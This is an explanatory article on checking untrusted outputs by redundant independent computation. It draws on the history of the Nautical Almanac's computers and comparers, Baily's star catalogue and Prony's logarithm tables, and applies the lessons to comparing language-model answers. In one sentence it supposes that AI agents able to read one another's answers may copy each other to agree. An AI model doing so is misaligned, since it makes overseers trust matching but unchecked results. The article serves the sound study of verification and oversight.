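# Redundant Independent Computation as a Way to Check Untrusted AI Outputs

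## Mathematical tables, human computers and the logic of checking by repetition

In redundant independent computation, two or more workers find the same result separately, and someone compares their answers to catch mistakes. The workers may be people, programs or AI models. The method suits anyone who needs an answer but cannot judge it, since comparing two answers takes much less skill than producing one. However, agreement is good evidence only if the workers were unlikely to make the same mistake, and those who rely on the same formula, reference book or training text may well do so.

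Makers of mathematical tables relied on redundant independent computation long before electronic computers existed, and they left good records of which errors it caught and missed.

### What tables were for, and who made them

A mathematical table lists the values of a quantity for a series of starting numbers, usually evenly spaced, so that the user can look a value up instead of calculating it. A table of logarithms lists 1.27875 next to 19, because 10 raised to the power 1.27875 is very nearly 19. The logarithms of two numbers add up to the logarithm of their product, so people with a lot of multiplying to do kept such a table at hand and added instead.

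Dionysius Lardner (1834), in *The Calculating Engine*, wrote that mathematical tables were used by surveyors, architects, carpenters and military engineers, by merchants and life insurers who needed tables of interest and annuities, and above all by astronomers and navigators. Predicting the position of a single fixed star took at least ten tables, and a ship's officer had no time to do that work at sea. According to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards*, the ready-made tables in the *Nautical Almanac*, a British annual of astronomical predictions, cut the time needed to calculate longitude from four hours to 30 minutes. Mathematicians needed tables too. De Mol and Durand-Richard (2016), in *Calculating Machines and numerical tables*, point out that many functions had no known exact formula, or had one too awkward to use, so mathematicians had to use approximate values.

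Human computers worked out these values for a living. Sadler's *A Personal History of H.M. Nautical Almanac Office* (2008) describes their work in the 1930s, when he joined the office. They filled in ruled sheets with 56 numbered lines and a column for each date. A cover sheet listed what to enter on each line and how to get it, for example by multiplying line 7 by line 10. A packet of about 61 sheets covered a year, and a junior computer usually did one line at a time through the whole packet. Nobody had to understand the astronomy. Even though Sadler had a Cambridge degree in mathematics, his colleagues showed him what to do without explaining why.

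Errors were common in mathematical tables. Lardner took forty volumes at random and found more than 3,700 errors acknowledged in their own lists of corrections. In *Automatic Computation*, Swade advises some caution about this count, because Lardner was promoting a calculating machine designed by the mathematician Charles Babbage, had learned from lecturing that audiences enjoyed scandalous errors, and did not account for the errors removed over decades of use. Since the errors Lardner counted had already been caught, the count is better evidence that mistakes were routine than that the tables were dangerous.

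### One number, from formula to printed page

Suppose a computer has to find the logarithm of 19 to five decimals. One route starts from 19 × 19 = 361, which equals 360 × (1 + 1/360), so that

2 log 19 = log 360 + log(1 + 1/360).

The computer looks up log 360, which is 2.5563025, and calculates the last term from the series 0.4342945 × (1/360 − 1/(2 × 360²) + …), which gives 0.0012047. The sum is 2.5575072 and half of that is 1.2787536, so the table entry is 1.27875.

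Errors can arise before anyone does any arithmetic. If the person who wrote the instructions put a plus where the series has a minus, the result is 1.2787553, which rounds to 1.27876, and every computer who follows the sheet correctly will get the same wrong figure. A wrong starting value can affect many entries, because table-makers often derived each entry from the one before. In the *Opus Palatinum*, a trigonometric table of 1596, the last nine figures of the first cotangent were wrong, and Lardner reports that the error shrank from entry to entry but disappeared only on the eighty-sixth page. Conventions can cause errors too. In 1925 the start of the astronomical day moved from noon to midnight. Sadler's office still had to use tables built on the old count, and its staff occasionally applied the twelve-hour shift in the wrong direction despite elaborate warnings.

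Some of the best evidence about slips of arithmetic comes from Taylor's *Logarithms*, published in London in 1792. A French calculator had worked out a similar set of tables without knowing of Taylor's, and a later comparison exposed nineteen errors in Taylor. Lardner traced eighteen of them to the computer forgetting to carry a one to the next column or carrying one where none was due. A single missed carry, in the sine of 25°5′4″, spoiled the next five entries as well. The errors clustered on one operation, which is a reason to expect that two computers using the same method will sometimes make mistakes at the same place.

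The computer then copies the result onto the sheet for the printer, and may write 1.27857 for 1.27875. Sadler counts replacing wrong figures on the printer's copy as another source of error. A compositor then sets the page in metal type, one piece to a digit, and may pick up the wrong piece. Type can also work loose after the proofreader has passed the page. The inking balls of the old presses sometimes pulled a piece out, and the pressman might put it back wrongly. Lardner blamed an accident of this sort for the one error in Taylor that had nothing to do with carrying, a 6 that should have been a 9. Because such accidents happen during a print run, the resulting errors may appear in only some copies of an edition.

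Corrections to published tables could also contain errors. The *Nautical Almanac* for 1832 printed the nineteen corrections to Taylor but got one of the angles wrong. The 1833 volume tried to correct that angle but introduced a new mistake.

### Three checks

In duplicate computation, at least two workers separately calculate the same quantity, and a comparer then checks their results against each other and settles any differences. Swade recounts that Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel were comparing the work of two human computers this way in 1821 when they found so many discrepancies that Babbage wished aloud that steam had done the calculations. The check catches mistakes that only one worker makes, but it can't catch errors introduced later at the printer's.

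A difference check subtracts neighbouring entries of a table, then neighbouring differences, and so on, until an isolated error shows as a break in the pattern. It needs only one computer's table. In *Checking by Differences*, Miller (1950) worked through an example with the incorrect value 1.27857 for the logarithm of 19 and recovered the correct figure from the size of the break. However, an error of up to about two units in the last decimal place may look like ordinary rounding in the fourth round of subtraction. A mistake that runs steadily through many entries may also produce no recognisable break.

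Cross-verification means comparing a result with one from a separate source, such as another published table. Babbage checked the proofs of his logarithm tables, number by number, against several earlier works. The last reading before the printer cast the pages as solid metal plates revealed 32 errors, and readings of the plates revealed eight more. Such comparisons can miss errors when one table was copied from the other, because the errors are copied too.

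Miller asked that a check be independent of the original calculation in its method as well as in its figures. The misplaced plus sign in the formula for log 19 shows why. Two computers following the same instruction sheet will both get 1.27876. The error is only about two thirds of a unit in the last decimal, so the differences may look normal. A table calculated from another formula would give 1.27875 instead, and someone would then have to find out which value was right.

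### Language models and the user who cannot judge

A language model is a program that uses a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, to produce text one small piece at a time. Developers set those numbers by training the network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Most language models choose each piece partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers.

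Wrong answers usually read as fluently as right ones. In the tests reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best single model answered about 90% of the questions correctly. A person without legal training cannot tell from the wording which of its answers are wrong. Specialists have the same difficulty when an answer is very long or goes beyond what they could have worked out themselves. The ship's officer with an almanac similarly had to trust that somebody had checked the figures.

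Asking a second model and comparing the answers is an obvious and often cheap check. Its value depends on how often both models get the same question wrong.

### What independence is worth

Two workers' errors are independent when an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. Putting the workers in separate rooms prevents copying but doesn't guarantee independence, because they may still share faulty instructions or a habit of dropping a carry. Errors that occur together more often than independence predicts are called correlated.

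Suppose that each of two workers gets 1% of entries wrong. If they are independent, both are wrong on 1% of 1%, or 0.01% of entries. To allow for correlation, score each worker 1 on an entry that is wrong and 0 on an entry that is right, and let r be the correlation coefficient between the two sets of scores. It is 0 under independence and 1 if the two workers are wrong on exactly the same entries. With p for the error rate of each worker, the definition of r gives

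rate at which both are wrong = p² + r·p(1 − p).

At p = 0.01 and r = 0.1 this is 0.0001 + 0.00099, or about 0.11%, eleven times the rate under independence. When one worker gets an entry wrong, even a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance that the other does too from 1% to about 11%.

For a table of 100,000 entries, with each worker wrong on 1,000 of them, the expected numbers are these:

| Correlation r | Entries where both are wrong | Entries where exactly one is wrong |
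|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,980 |
| 0.1 | 109 | 1,782 |
| 0.5 | 505 | 990 |

The right-hand column shows the disagreements that the comparer is certain to see, which become fewer as the correlation rises. Someone who judged the work by the number of disagreements would think the pair with r = 0.5 was the most careful, even though every worker in the table has the same error rate and that pair has the most errors in common.

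Workers' errors can be correlated even when the workers have no contact and their instructions are sound, because some entries are harder than others and everyone is more likely to get them wrong. The correlation is considerable for AI models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that it averaged 0.46 and 0.38 between pairs of models on two sets of test questions.

Two computers can get the same entry wrong and still give different answers. Suppose one writes 1.27857 for log 19, where the correct value is 1.27875. The comparer sees a difference if the other writes the correct value or makes a different error, such as 1.27885. Comparison misses the error only when both write 1.27857, which is an identical error. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the number of undetected errors. If half of the 109 joint errors in the middle row of the table were identical,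 about 55 wrong entries would pass.

That share depends on the kind of mistake. Random slips can produce many different wrong numbers, so two of them will rarely match. But everyone who forgets the same carry or uses the same wrong sign in the formula gets the same wrong number. Multiple-choice questions leave even less room for wrong answers to differ. In the Colombian law tests, the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

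### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

A check may detect an error without locating or correcting it. Detecting an error means learning that something is wrong, locating it means finding which figure is wrong, and correcting it means obtaining the right figure.

Comparing two workers' results can reveal an error but cannot correct it. When the results for an entry differ, at least one is wrong, and possibly both, but the comparison does not show which. Someone has to go back over the calculation, and that takes more skill than noticing that two numbers differ. A person who turned to comparison because they could not do the work themselves learns only that the entry is in doubt. A difference check can do better with an isolated error, as in Miller's example, because the break in the pattern points to the faulty entry and its size gives the correction.

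With three workers, a majority vote can settle a disagreement by accepting the answer that at least two of them give. If only one figure differs, the vote identifies it and supplies a replacement without anyone redoing the calculation. If all three differ, there is no majority and the case goes back to the comparer.

Always accepting the majority answer can let errors through. If three independent workers each err on 1% of entries, at least two are wrong on about 0.03% of entries, three times the rate at which both members of a pair are wrong. If those two wrong answers match, the vote accepts the error and discards the one correct answer. A comparer who investigated the dissenting figure instead of accepting the majority could still have found the mistake.

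## The Nautical Almanac and the star catalogue: two computers and a comparer

Nevil Maskelyne became Britain's Astronomer Royal in 1765 and relied on duplicate computation to produce the *Nautical Almanac* until his death in 1811. The historian Mary Croarken described the small network of human computers who prepared the tables in *Tabulating the heavens* (2003). She later explained their routine in a talk published in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2007).

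The almanac's most important tables gave lunar distances, the predicted angles between the Moon and the Sun or a star, at three-hour intervals of Greenwich time. A navigator measured one of these angles from the deck, used the tables to find the Greenwich time predicted for that angle, and compared it with the ship's local time. Each hour of difference meant 15 degrees of longitude.

With this method, an error in the predicted angle caused an error about 27 times as large in the ship's longitude, because the Moon moves only a little over half a degree an hour against the stars while the Earth turns 15 degrees. According to Croarken, a single wrong digit could cause an error of up to 60 miles, which could be fatal to a ship approaching land in poor visibility.

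### Piecework by post

Maskelyne employed between four and nine people at a time and 35 in all. They worked at home, from the north-east of England to Cornwall, and most fitted the calculations around jobs as clergymen, schoolmasters or surveyors. Some were accomplished mathematicians. George Witchell and Israel Lyons, who worked on the first almanacs, had each devised a method of correcting lunar observations, according to Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of Nevil Maskelyne*.

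Even so, everyone had to calculate in the prescribed way. Each new computer received books, tables and written "computing rules", one for each kind of calculation. When Maskelyne changed a rule, he wrote to each computer, often with a worked example. He also expected the books back, and after one computer, Philip Turner, died in 1800 owing rent, Maskelyne had to pay £10 to recover them from a pawnshop.

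Calculating a single figure in the almanac could take up to 12 look-ups in other tables and 14 arithmetical operations, most of them on base-60 numbers such as degrees, minutes and seconds. Because both computers followed the same rules, someone could compare their results figure by figure, but an error in a rule or book they shared would affect both sets of results. Lardner reports that the astronomer Francis Baily found more than five hundred errors in the solar and lunar tables that computers had used for many years to calculate the almanac.

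Maskelyne paid by the piece. Colonial Williamsburg gives a computer's pay as £70 for the 1767 almanac and £6 5s for each month of tables in 1773, or £75 for a full year. During the Napoleonic Wars, when prices were rising steeply, the rates for an almanac reached £225 for a computer and £250 for a comparer, who earned only a ninth more for catching the computers' errors.

### What the comparer did

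Maskelyne gave each month of the almanac to two computers, who sent their handwritten tables to Greenwich three weeks to four months later. He passed the tables on to the comparer, who looked for differences and sent corrections back to the computers. The comparer also calculated some typical values from scratch to catch errors common to both sets.

The two computers split the work of calculating the Moon's own position instead of duplicating it. One calculated its longitude and latitude for noon each day, and the other, known as the anti-computer, did so for midnight. The comparer merged the two lists and applied a difference check with six rounds of subtraction. Once satisfied, the comparer returned the merged list to the computers, who filled in the Moon's position for every three hours and used those positions to calculate the lunar distances.

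Dividing the work this way took less work than having both computers find every position. It could also expose a mistake that a difference check on one person's table would miss. Suppose the noon computer misread a rule and made every position 1 unit too large. In a list of noon positions alone, this constant error disappears at the first subtraction. In the merged list, the errors run 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The first subtraction turns them into −1, 1, −1, 1, and each further subtraction doubles their size, so after the sixth they alternate between 32 and −32.

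But if both computers misread the rule in the same way, every entry may be off by 1, and subtracting each entry from the next cancels the error. The comparer's own values could reveal it, unless the comparer also misread the rule or took a number from the same faulty table.

The almanac was highly regarded for its accuracy in Maskelyne's lifetime. Croarken doubts that comparing two results deserves most of the credit, because repeating a calculation is not the most efficient or effective way to find errors. She gives more weight to Maskelyne's care in training his computers and having them check their own work before they posted it. Letters between computers show that they used difference checks themselves.

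Maskelyne also checked the almanac each year against its French counterpart, the *Connaissance des temps*, and published any necessary corrections. The French list of corrections was usually longer, which is only mild evidence that the British tables were more accurate.

The two almanacs were not entirely separate, either. Maskelyne took the idea of ready-made lunar tables from the French almanac for 1761, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *How did astronomers including Nevil Maskelyne, fifth Astronomer Royal, help solve the longitude problem?* In 1774 a critic took the agreement between the British and French figures as proof of copying. An article from Royal Museums Greenwich (2012) suggests that the French had copied the British. Wherever they had, comparing the two almanacs did not give Maskelyne an independent check on his figures.

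*Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the almanac's accuracy later became a subject of satire and criticism, and that the work seems to have suffered after Maskelyne's death. The method of two computers and a comparer evidently depended a good deal on who ran it.

### Joseph Keech and Reuben Robbins

In 1770 the comparer Malachy Hitchins found that two computers, Joseph Keech and Reuben Robbins, had been copying each other's work. Their tables were too similar to have been calculated separately. Maskelyne dismissed both men and demanded that they pay for the extra work they had caused Hitchins. Keech and Robbins lived in London, belonged to the same social circle and went to the same coffee house. From then on, Maskelyne tried to give each month to two computers who lived far apart.

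This account comes from Croarken's talk for the Computer Conservation Society. Croarken does not say which tables the men had copied or what exactly gave them away, and does not give their side of the story. Maskelyne's papers would be one-sided on that, as would the minutes of the Board of Longitude, the public body responsible for the almanac. According to Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*, the minutes are incomplete, partly inaccurate, and in many cases based on Maskelyne's notes.

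One sign of copying that Hitchins could have noticed is a lack of disagreements. Suppose that a month's work contains 1,000 figures and that each computer gets 1% of them wrong, independently of the other. The comparer should then find about 20 disagreements, and the chance of finding none is about two in a billion. But a comparer who did not know the pair's usual error rate could mistake very good work for copying. If each computer gets only 0.1% wrong, the comparer should expect two disagreements, and an honest pair will produce none about 14% of the time.

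The other possible clue is a set of shared mistakes. Two honest computers may occasionally write the same wrong figure, but they are unlikely to do so repeatedly where the calculation is easy. A comparer can use this clue only after discovering that the figures are wrong, and matching figures give him no reason to check. Hitchins, however, could have found a wrong figure on which both men agreed by using the differences or his own calculated values.

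Keech and Robbins each earned roughly £6 for a month of tables. By doing half the calculations each and copying the rest, two computers could collect the same money for little more than half the work. They would also avoid most of the letters and corrections that followed every disagreement, which even careful, honest computers had to deal with because everyone makes some mistakes. When pay or convenience depends on agreement, people are tempted to copy because it is the easiest way to agree.

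If one computer copies the other's results, the comparer is worse off than with a single unchecked computer. Both sets now contain every mistake made by the man who did the calculation. The employer has paid for the work twice and is likely to trust the results more because they match.

Maskelyne's response made copying slower and riskier. Two computers in distant counties could no longer compare sheets in person, and in the 1770s a letter between London and Cambridge took three days. They could still write to each other, and the faster mail coaches introduced in 1784 cut the journey to a day. Distance discouraged copying, but the risk came from a comparer who might notice it and an employer willing to dismiss people. AI agents that can read one another's answers can also copy, even if nobody has told them to agree.

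Giving one computer the noon positions and the other the midnight ones left less opportunity for copying, because the two had no figures in common. But an anti-computer who had seen the noon list could still have estimated each midnight position from the noon positions before and after it. These estimates would have run smoothly between the noon figures and might well have passed the difference check.

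Maskelyne could not see who was doing the work. For years his accounts named John Edwards, a clergyman in Ludlow, as one of the computers. When Edwards died in 1784, it emerged that his wife Mary had been doing nearly all the calculations. She was very good at them, and Maskelyne kept her on under her own name. No harm came of it, but a comparer working at a distance could miss a more serious problem. He can test whether the figures on a sheet are right without knowing who wrote them, but the figures give only indirect evidence of whether two sheets were produced independently.

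### The wrong position of χ Cephei

Keeping people apart could not have prevented an error that Baily found in a star catalogue. The Astronomical Society of London had paid for the calculations, which were published in 1827 in Baily's *New tables for facilitating the computation of precession, aberration and nutation*. The tables covered 2,881 stars, with positions for the first day of 1830. According to the *History of the Royal Astronomical Society*, they also included several constants for each star, for calculating the small corrections needed on a particular date.

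According to Lardner, two people calculated the catalogue separately, and William Stratford, who later took charge of the *Nautical Almanac*, compared their results with great care. For the star χ Cephei, both computers gave an incorrect right ascension, the coordinate for a star's east–west position in the sky. Their results agreed in every figure, and Stratford did not notice the error.

Baily was recalculating part of the catalogue when a discrepancy made him suspect this entry. He worked out the star's position again and got exactly the same wrong result. He discovered that he had made the same mistake as the others only by accident, when he went through the calculation a second time.

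Baily provides the best evidence that copying was not to blame. He suspected the printed figure and was looking for the error in it, so he had no reason to copy it, yet his own arithmetic gave the same figure.

The two computers and Baily all made the same mistake in calculating the star. Stratford missed the error too, but as far as Lardner reports, he did not recalculate the star. He was comparing two figures that matched, which is enough to explain his failure. It does not explain why the other three went wrong at the same place.

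All three may have started from the same wrong observation, or taken a number from the same misprinted table. Lardner's account is evidence against this, though not decisive. Baily found the mistake by repeating the operation, which should have given the same wrong answer if he had reused a bad number. Lardner also says that Baily had "inadvertently committed the same error", which sounds like a slip of his own.

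A confusing instruction would fit better. So would a step in the calculation where people naturally go wrong. Catalogue work had plenty of these. The Earth's axis slowly changes direction, a motion called precession, and so a star's coordinates drift from year to year. To bring an old position up to 1830, a computer had to multiply the number of years by the annual change in right ascension, which in seconds of time is approximately

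3.07 + 1.34 × sin α × tan δ,

where α is the right ascension expressed as an angle and δ is the declination, the star's angular distance north or south of the celestial equator. For half the sky, sin α is negative, and the second term of the formula changes sign.

For an invented star with α = 330° and δ = 60°, sin α is −0.5 and tan δ is 1.732. The second term is therefore −1.16, and the annual change is 1.91 seconds, or about 57 seconds over 30 years. Every computer who forgets the minus sign gets the same wrong answer of 4.23 seconds a year, or about 127 seconds over 30 years.

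We don't know whether anything like this happened with χ Cephei, because Lardner does not identify the faulty step, the size of the error or the instructions that the two computers had. Unfortunately, he also does not say what discrepancy first made Baily suspicious and so led him to an error that two computers and an examiner had missed. Without that discrepancy, Baily would have had every reason to treat his first result as a third confirmation.

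Lardner was promoting Babbage's machine, so a story in which careful people all fail suited him. But he cites the Astronomical Society's own *Memoirs*, where his readers could check it, and he names people who were still active in astronomy. He adds that Stratford had seen the same thing more than once. Gaspard de Prony, who directed the great French logarithm tables, often received the same wrong number from three or more computers, although some of them may have copied.

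### Copying and coincidence

Both kinds of agreement leave the comparer with two matching wrong figures, but they let through very different numbers of errors. Imagine a catalogue of 2,881 stars in which ten have a step that invites one particular slip, such as the lost minus sign. One computer in three makes that slip on each of these stars, independently of the others. On the remaining 2,871 stars, each computer makes random slips 1% of the time, and two random slips almost never produce the same wrong figure. The expected numbers of wrong entries on which the two results agree are these:

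| How the two sets of results came about | Random slips | Natural slips |
|---|---|---|
| One person calculates and the other copies | 29 | 3.3 |
| Both calculate separately by the same method | almost none | 1.1 |

Stopping the copying cuts the undetected errors from about 32 to about 1, so Maskelyne had good reason to separate his computers. But the remaining error comes from two people making the same natural slip, and moving them further apart would not prevent it.

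Inspection has the same limitation. In this example an honest pair disagrees on about 61 stars and a pair who copied everything disagrees on none, so a comparer who looks at the work as a whole can tell them apart. But if an honest pair makes the same natural slip on one star, they still disagree on about 61 others. Their sheets look like any other honest pair's, and the comparer has no reason to check the star they both got wrong.

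A different method may avoid the tempting step altogether, and Lardner thought duplicate computation more decisive when the two computers used different methods. Adding more people who use the old method helps much less reliably. A third computer reduces the expected number of natural slips on which everyone agrees from 1.1 to about 0.4. But if the step misleads nine computers in ten, a third computer only reduces the expected number of stars for which everyone agrees on a wrong figure from about 8.1 of the ten to about 7.3.

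## De Prony's logarithm tables: every value computed twice

In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony's staff in Paris calculated a huge set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables twice, and both manuscripts survive. In *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, Roegel (2011) examined samples of both and recalculated the tables with modern software. He found that the manuscripts are nearly identical except in one section, and that a wrong value in one almost always appears in the other.

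The tables grew out of the metric system. Revolutionary France divided the quarter circle into 100 degrees instead of 90, which required new trigonometric tables. Prony directed the Bureau du Cadastre, an office meant to work out the tax on each property. By Prony's account, Lazare Carnot, a government leader, asked him in 1793 for the greatest monument of calculation ever made or even conceived. Peaucelle (2012), in *Le détail du calendrier de calcul des tables de Prony*, argues that Prony had suggested the order himself. The core of each manuscript fills 17 large volumes, which give the logarithms of the numbers up to 200,000, along with sines and the logarithms of sines and tangents.

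### From one pivot to the next

Prony divided the work among three groups. In the first, five or six mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, worked out the formulas and decided how many decimals to carry. The second group, who knew calculus, calculated the pivots, prepared sheets for the third group and checked the sheets that came back. The third and largest group only had to add, subtract and write clearly.

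Prony later said that he got the idea from Adam Smith's description of a pin factory. Roegel points out that the comparison is loose, because Smith's workers each performed a different operation while most of Prony's computers performed the same one. Having them do the same operation made duplicate computation simple to arrange, since any sheet could go to any two of them.

Above 10,000, every 200th number was a pivot. The second group could easily find each pivot's logarithm from the finished table of the first 10,000 logarithms. For 10,200, they could look up log 102 and add 2. They also used formulas to calculate six differences for each pivot. The first difference is the step from one logarithm to the next, the second is the change in that step, and so on.

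The logarithm of 10,000 is 4, the first difference is 0.000043427277 and the second is −0.000000004342. The computer adds the first difference to 4 and gets log 10,001 = 4.000043427277. He then adds the second difference to the first, which gives a slightly smaller first difference of 0.000043422935, and adds that to get log 10,002 = 4.000086850212. The real sheets had more decimals, and they had more columns because the second, third and fourth differences also change slowly.

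A sheet of four pages held 200 steps, and each new value took about five additions or subtractions. When he asked for a raise, Louis Saget, one of the computers, claimed to produce 200 logarithms a day, so a sheet was about a day's work for a good computer.

The first check came at the last line of a sheet. After 200 steps from 10,000, the computer arrived at a logarithm for 10,200, which the second group had already found from a formula. Too large a difference between the two values meant there was a mistake. Many early mistakes were easy to see by then because they grew with each step. An error of one unit in the starting second difference made the final logarithm wrong by 19,900 of those units, and an error of one unit in the third difference made it wrong by more than 1.3 million. The computers therefore carried 14 decimals in the logarithms, 16 in the first differences and 18 in the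 second to limit rounding errors.

Even so, a run without mistakes did not end exactly on the next pivot. When Roegel repeated the additions with the usual rounding, the run from 10,600 to 10,800 ended 43 units too low in the fourteenth decimal. Checkers had to accept gaps of this size, so they could miss a small error. The check also could not catch a digit miscopied on a single line. The computers did their sums on separate drafts and copied the results onto the final sheets, so such a mistake would not affect the last value.

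A second computer's sheet could reveal that miscopied digit. It could also help locate the error when a run missed its pivot. From the gap at the end, the comparer could tell that one of roughly a thousand additions was wrong, but not which one. With two sheets, he could find the first line where they differed and repeat that addition. The next pivot would then help him confirm that the corrected run was right.

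In one case both computers certainly started from the same incorrect figures, though the error did little harm. The formulas for the differences left out some very small terms, so the sixth difference was wrong by about one unit in its last place for numbers just above 10,000. After 200 steps, this error changes the logarithm by less than one unit in the fourteenth decimal.

### Fewer people than the legend says

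Prony's own figures greatly overstate the size of the project. In 1801 he wrote of 60 or 80 computers, and in 1832 of 150 to 200. Roegel checked the payrolls and concluded that there were probably never more than 20 or 25 at a time. In 1795 the astronomer Jérôme Lalande counted 15, who produced 600 results a day.

Roegel's estimate fits the amount of work. If each computer produced 100 correct values a day, calculating 400,000 values twice would take 8,000 working days, or 500 days for 16 people. Every name he found on the sheets also appears in the pay records, so a large hidden workforce is unlikely. Roegel thinks perhaps two or three of the computers had been hairdressers. He traces the popular story to a lecture of 1824, which described the computers as hairdressers who had lost their work when the Revolution changed the fashion.

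Peaucelle's count is higher. He found a list by Prony of 58 people who had worked on the tables at one time or another, including mathematicians and checkers. In a shorter article, *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* (2012), he adds that 45 of the office's 75 employees were at one stage recalculating or checking. They included 16 geographers whom Prony had recruited to survey Paris. Roegel's 20 to 25 may therefore be too low for the busiest period, but no payroll supports a figure close to 150.

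The small numbers matter because Prony could not keep his computers apart as Maskelyne had tried to. They worked in the same building, the Palais Bourbon, and some contributed to both manuscripts. Roegel lists 15 people who signed sheets in the logarithms of numbers, and five of them signed sheets in both manuscripts. None of the signed runs is the same in the two manuscripts, so there is no evidence that anyone calculated the same run twice.

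It is also unclear whether the two sets were made at the same time. Roegel believes the second and third groups each had two sections, which worked in parallel until about the middle of 1796. According to Peaucelle, the computers finished the first set in March 1795. He thinks Prony ordered the second only after errors turned up in a shorter table the office had made that spring, and that recalculating and correcting lasted from November 1795 to February 1798.

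Peaucelle relies mainly on the dates when the printer delivered blank sheets and on Prony's announcement that the work was complete. But Lalande already reported in 1795 that Prony's staff did every calculation twice, and a plan of 1 January 1795 for checking the printed pages assumed there would be two manuscripts. Perhaps the computers duplicated some tables from the start and others later. The later the second calculation began, the more finished sheets from the first were in the office for people to consult.

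### How the two sets came to match

Human computers who work separately should differ in their slips and in the small decisions their instructions leave open. But the two manuscripts share oddities, such as which difference the computer treated as constant over a stretch of the table. Someone also pasted strips of paper over faulty figures, sometimes over entire columns, and in Roegel's samples the same strips seem to be in both sets.

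Roegel infers that when two sheets differed, the comparers had one of them redone until both were the same. This is a reasonable way to correct errors, but while a match between the original sheets is evidence from two calculations, a match after correction may only mean that somebody made them agree. If the comparer trusts the wrong sheet, the error spreads from one manuscript to the other and the only correct value is lost.

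Roegel describes an error in the sine table at 0.0250 of a quadrant (2.25 ordinary degrees), where somebody copied a 9 as a 4. The following values are also wrong, so the mistake must have happened before anyone calculated them, not when a computer wrote out the finished results. Both manuscripts have the wrong values.

A misread digit is not surprising, since about twenty people wrote the sheets and some of their figures are hard to read. Both computers may have misread the same badly written 9, or one may have misread it and a comparer may then have changed the other sheet to agree. The finished manuscripts look the same in either case, so comparing them does not show which happened.

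An error at 0.00243 of a quadrant is better evidence of how the sets were reconciled. It is in an auxiliary table for small angles, which gives the logarithm of the ratio between an arc and its sine. A computer made an addition mistake in one set only, and someone later corrected it there. But nobody corrected the values derived from the mistake, which remain wrong for twelve pages in both manuscripts.

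The second set never contained the original slip, so its own additions could not have produced those wrong values, which must have come from the first set. Roegel concludes that at least one person decided to conceal an error.

An invented table whose entries rise by 7 shows how this can happen. The computer of set A makes the third entry 115 instead of 114 and carries on from there, while the computer of set B gets everything right:

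| Stage | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Both computers finish | 100, 107, 115, 122, 129 | 100, 107, 114, 121, 128 |
| Someone changes the later entries of B to match A | 100, 107, 115, 122, 129 | 100, 107, 114, 122, 129 |
| Someone corrects the original slip in A | 100, 107, 114, 122, 129 | 100, 107, 114, 122, 129 |

The two sets now agree on every entry, but the last two entries in each are wrong, so comparing the sets would not reveal the errors. The differences between neighbouring entries in either set are 7, 7, 8 and 7, so a difference check would still show where the errors began.

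Prony's staff also sometimes repaired a run that missed its pivot without finding the mistake. They started from the next pivot, worked backwards for a short distance and pasted a strip of new values over the old ones. Pierre Lefort, a French engineer who published the first detailed analysis of the tables in 1858, thought these corrections were arbitrary. Roegel worked out how they were made from their differences, which belong to the following run. In one table of logarithms of tangents, for example, the last 20 entries before 0.73000 are on a pasted strip, and the fifth difference jumps from 71 to 74 where the strip begins.

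The new entries are probably quite accurate, since they are close to a correct pivot, but they agree with that pivot only because the computer started from it. The original mistake may still be above the strip, and checking the end of the run can no longer reveal it. Almost all of these repairs also appear in both manuscripts.

### The section where the manuscripts differ

The exception to the general agreement is the table of the first 10,000 logarithms, which the computers worked out to 19 decimals. They did not fill it in by addition between pivots. For a prime number x, they used its two neighbours:

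log x = ½ log(x + 1) + ½ log(x − 1) + M × [1/(2x² − 1) + ⅓ × 1/(2x² − 1)³ + …]

Here M is 0.4342945, to seven decimals. To find log 103, a computer needed log 102 and log 104. He could get these by adding the logarithms of smaller primes, since 102 = 2 × 3 × 17 and 104 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 13. Any other number that is not prime can be split up in the same way.

Roegel thinks that the two sets of computers worked independently here and that nobody compared the results properly, or perhaps at all. They may have used different formulas or dropped different terms from the series. In a sample of 120 odd numbers from 1163 to 1401, the last four decimals differ in 114 cases, usually by only a few units. Most of the values in the set at the Paris Observatory are right, while almost all of those in the set at the Institut de France are wrong. These are the last four decimals for three of the numbers:

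| Number | Observatory | Institut | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1163 | 4114 | 4110 | 4114 |
| 1303 | 6916 | 6902 | 6906 |
| 1401 | 6000 | 6000 | 6004 |

In this sample, agreement between the two sets is a bad sign. They agree on only six numbers, and four of those are wrong. The Institut's figures are nearly always a few units too low, so the Observatory's figures usually match them only when they are too low by the same amount. The errors are so small that such matches can occur without copying.

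None of this matters to someone who needs twelve decimals. The disagreement is useful because it shows which digits are uncertain. If the comparers had reconciled this section like the others, both sets might now have the same last digits, and a reader would have no warning that many of those digits were wrong.

Peaucelle found a more serious error in the same section. In the Institut's manuscript, someone changed the logarithm of 3939 to a wrong value from the third decimal onwards. The Observatory's manuscript has the correct value. The entry for 39,390 also has the correct decimals, which are the same because multiplying a number by ten doesn't change the decimals of its logarithm. A comparer could have caught the error by checking the altered value against either entry. Peaucelle thinks the error passed from the Institut's copy into early printings of Jean-François Callet's popular table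 of 1795.

### Checking every fifth or tenth result

In a preface to part of the sine table, Prony wrote that the computers who filled in the values between pivots had checked only every fifth or tenth result, and sometimes even fewer, so the printer's proofs would have to be checked against both manuscripts.

This shortcut works well for an error that carries over from one line to the next, because it will still be there at the next checkpoint, but it can easily miss a digit miscopied on one line. Someone who checks every fifth line has a one in five chance of finding that digit, and someone who checks every tenth has a one in ten chance. To correct a mistake that carries over, the checker also has to go back to the line where it began and change every line after it. If he changes only some of them, he leaves a break like the one at 0.00243.

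The plan for the proofs was much stricter and called for eight correctors in two groups of four. In each group, two people would hold the manuscripts and two the printed pages, and the second group would repeat the work the next day. If the four printed copies did not show the same corrections, the printer had to supply new proofs and the procedure would start again.

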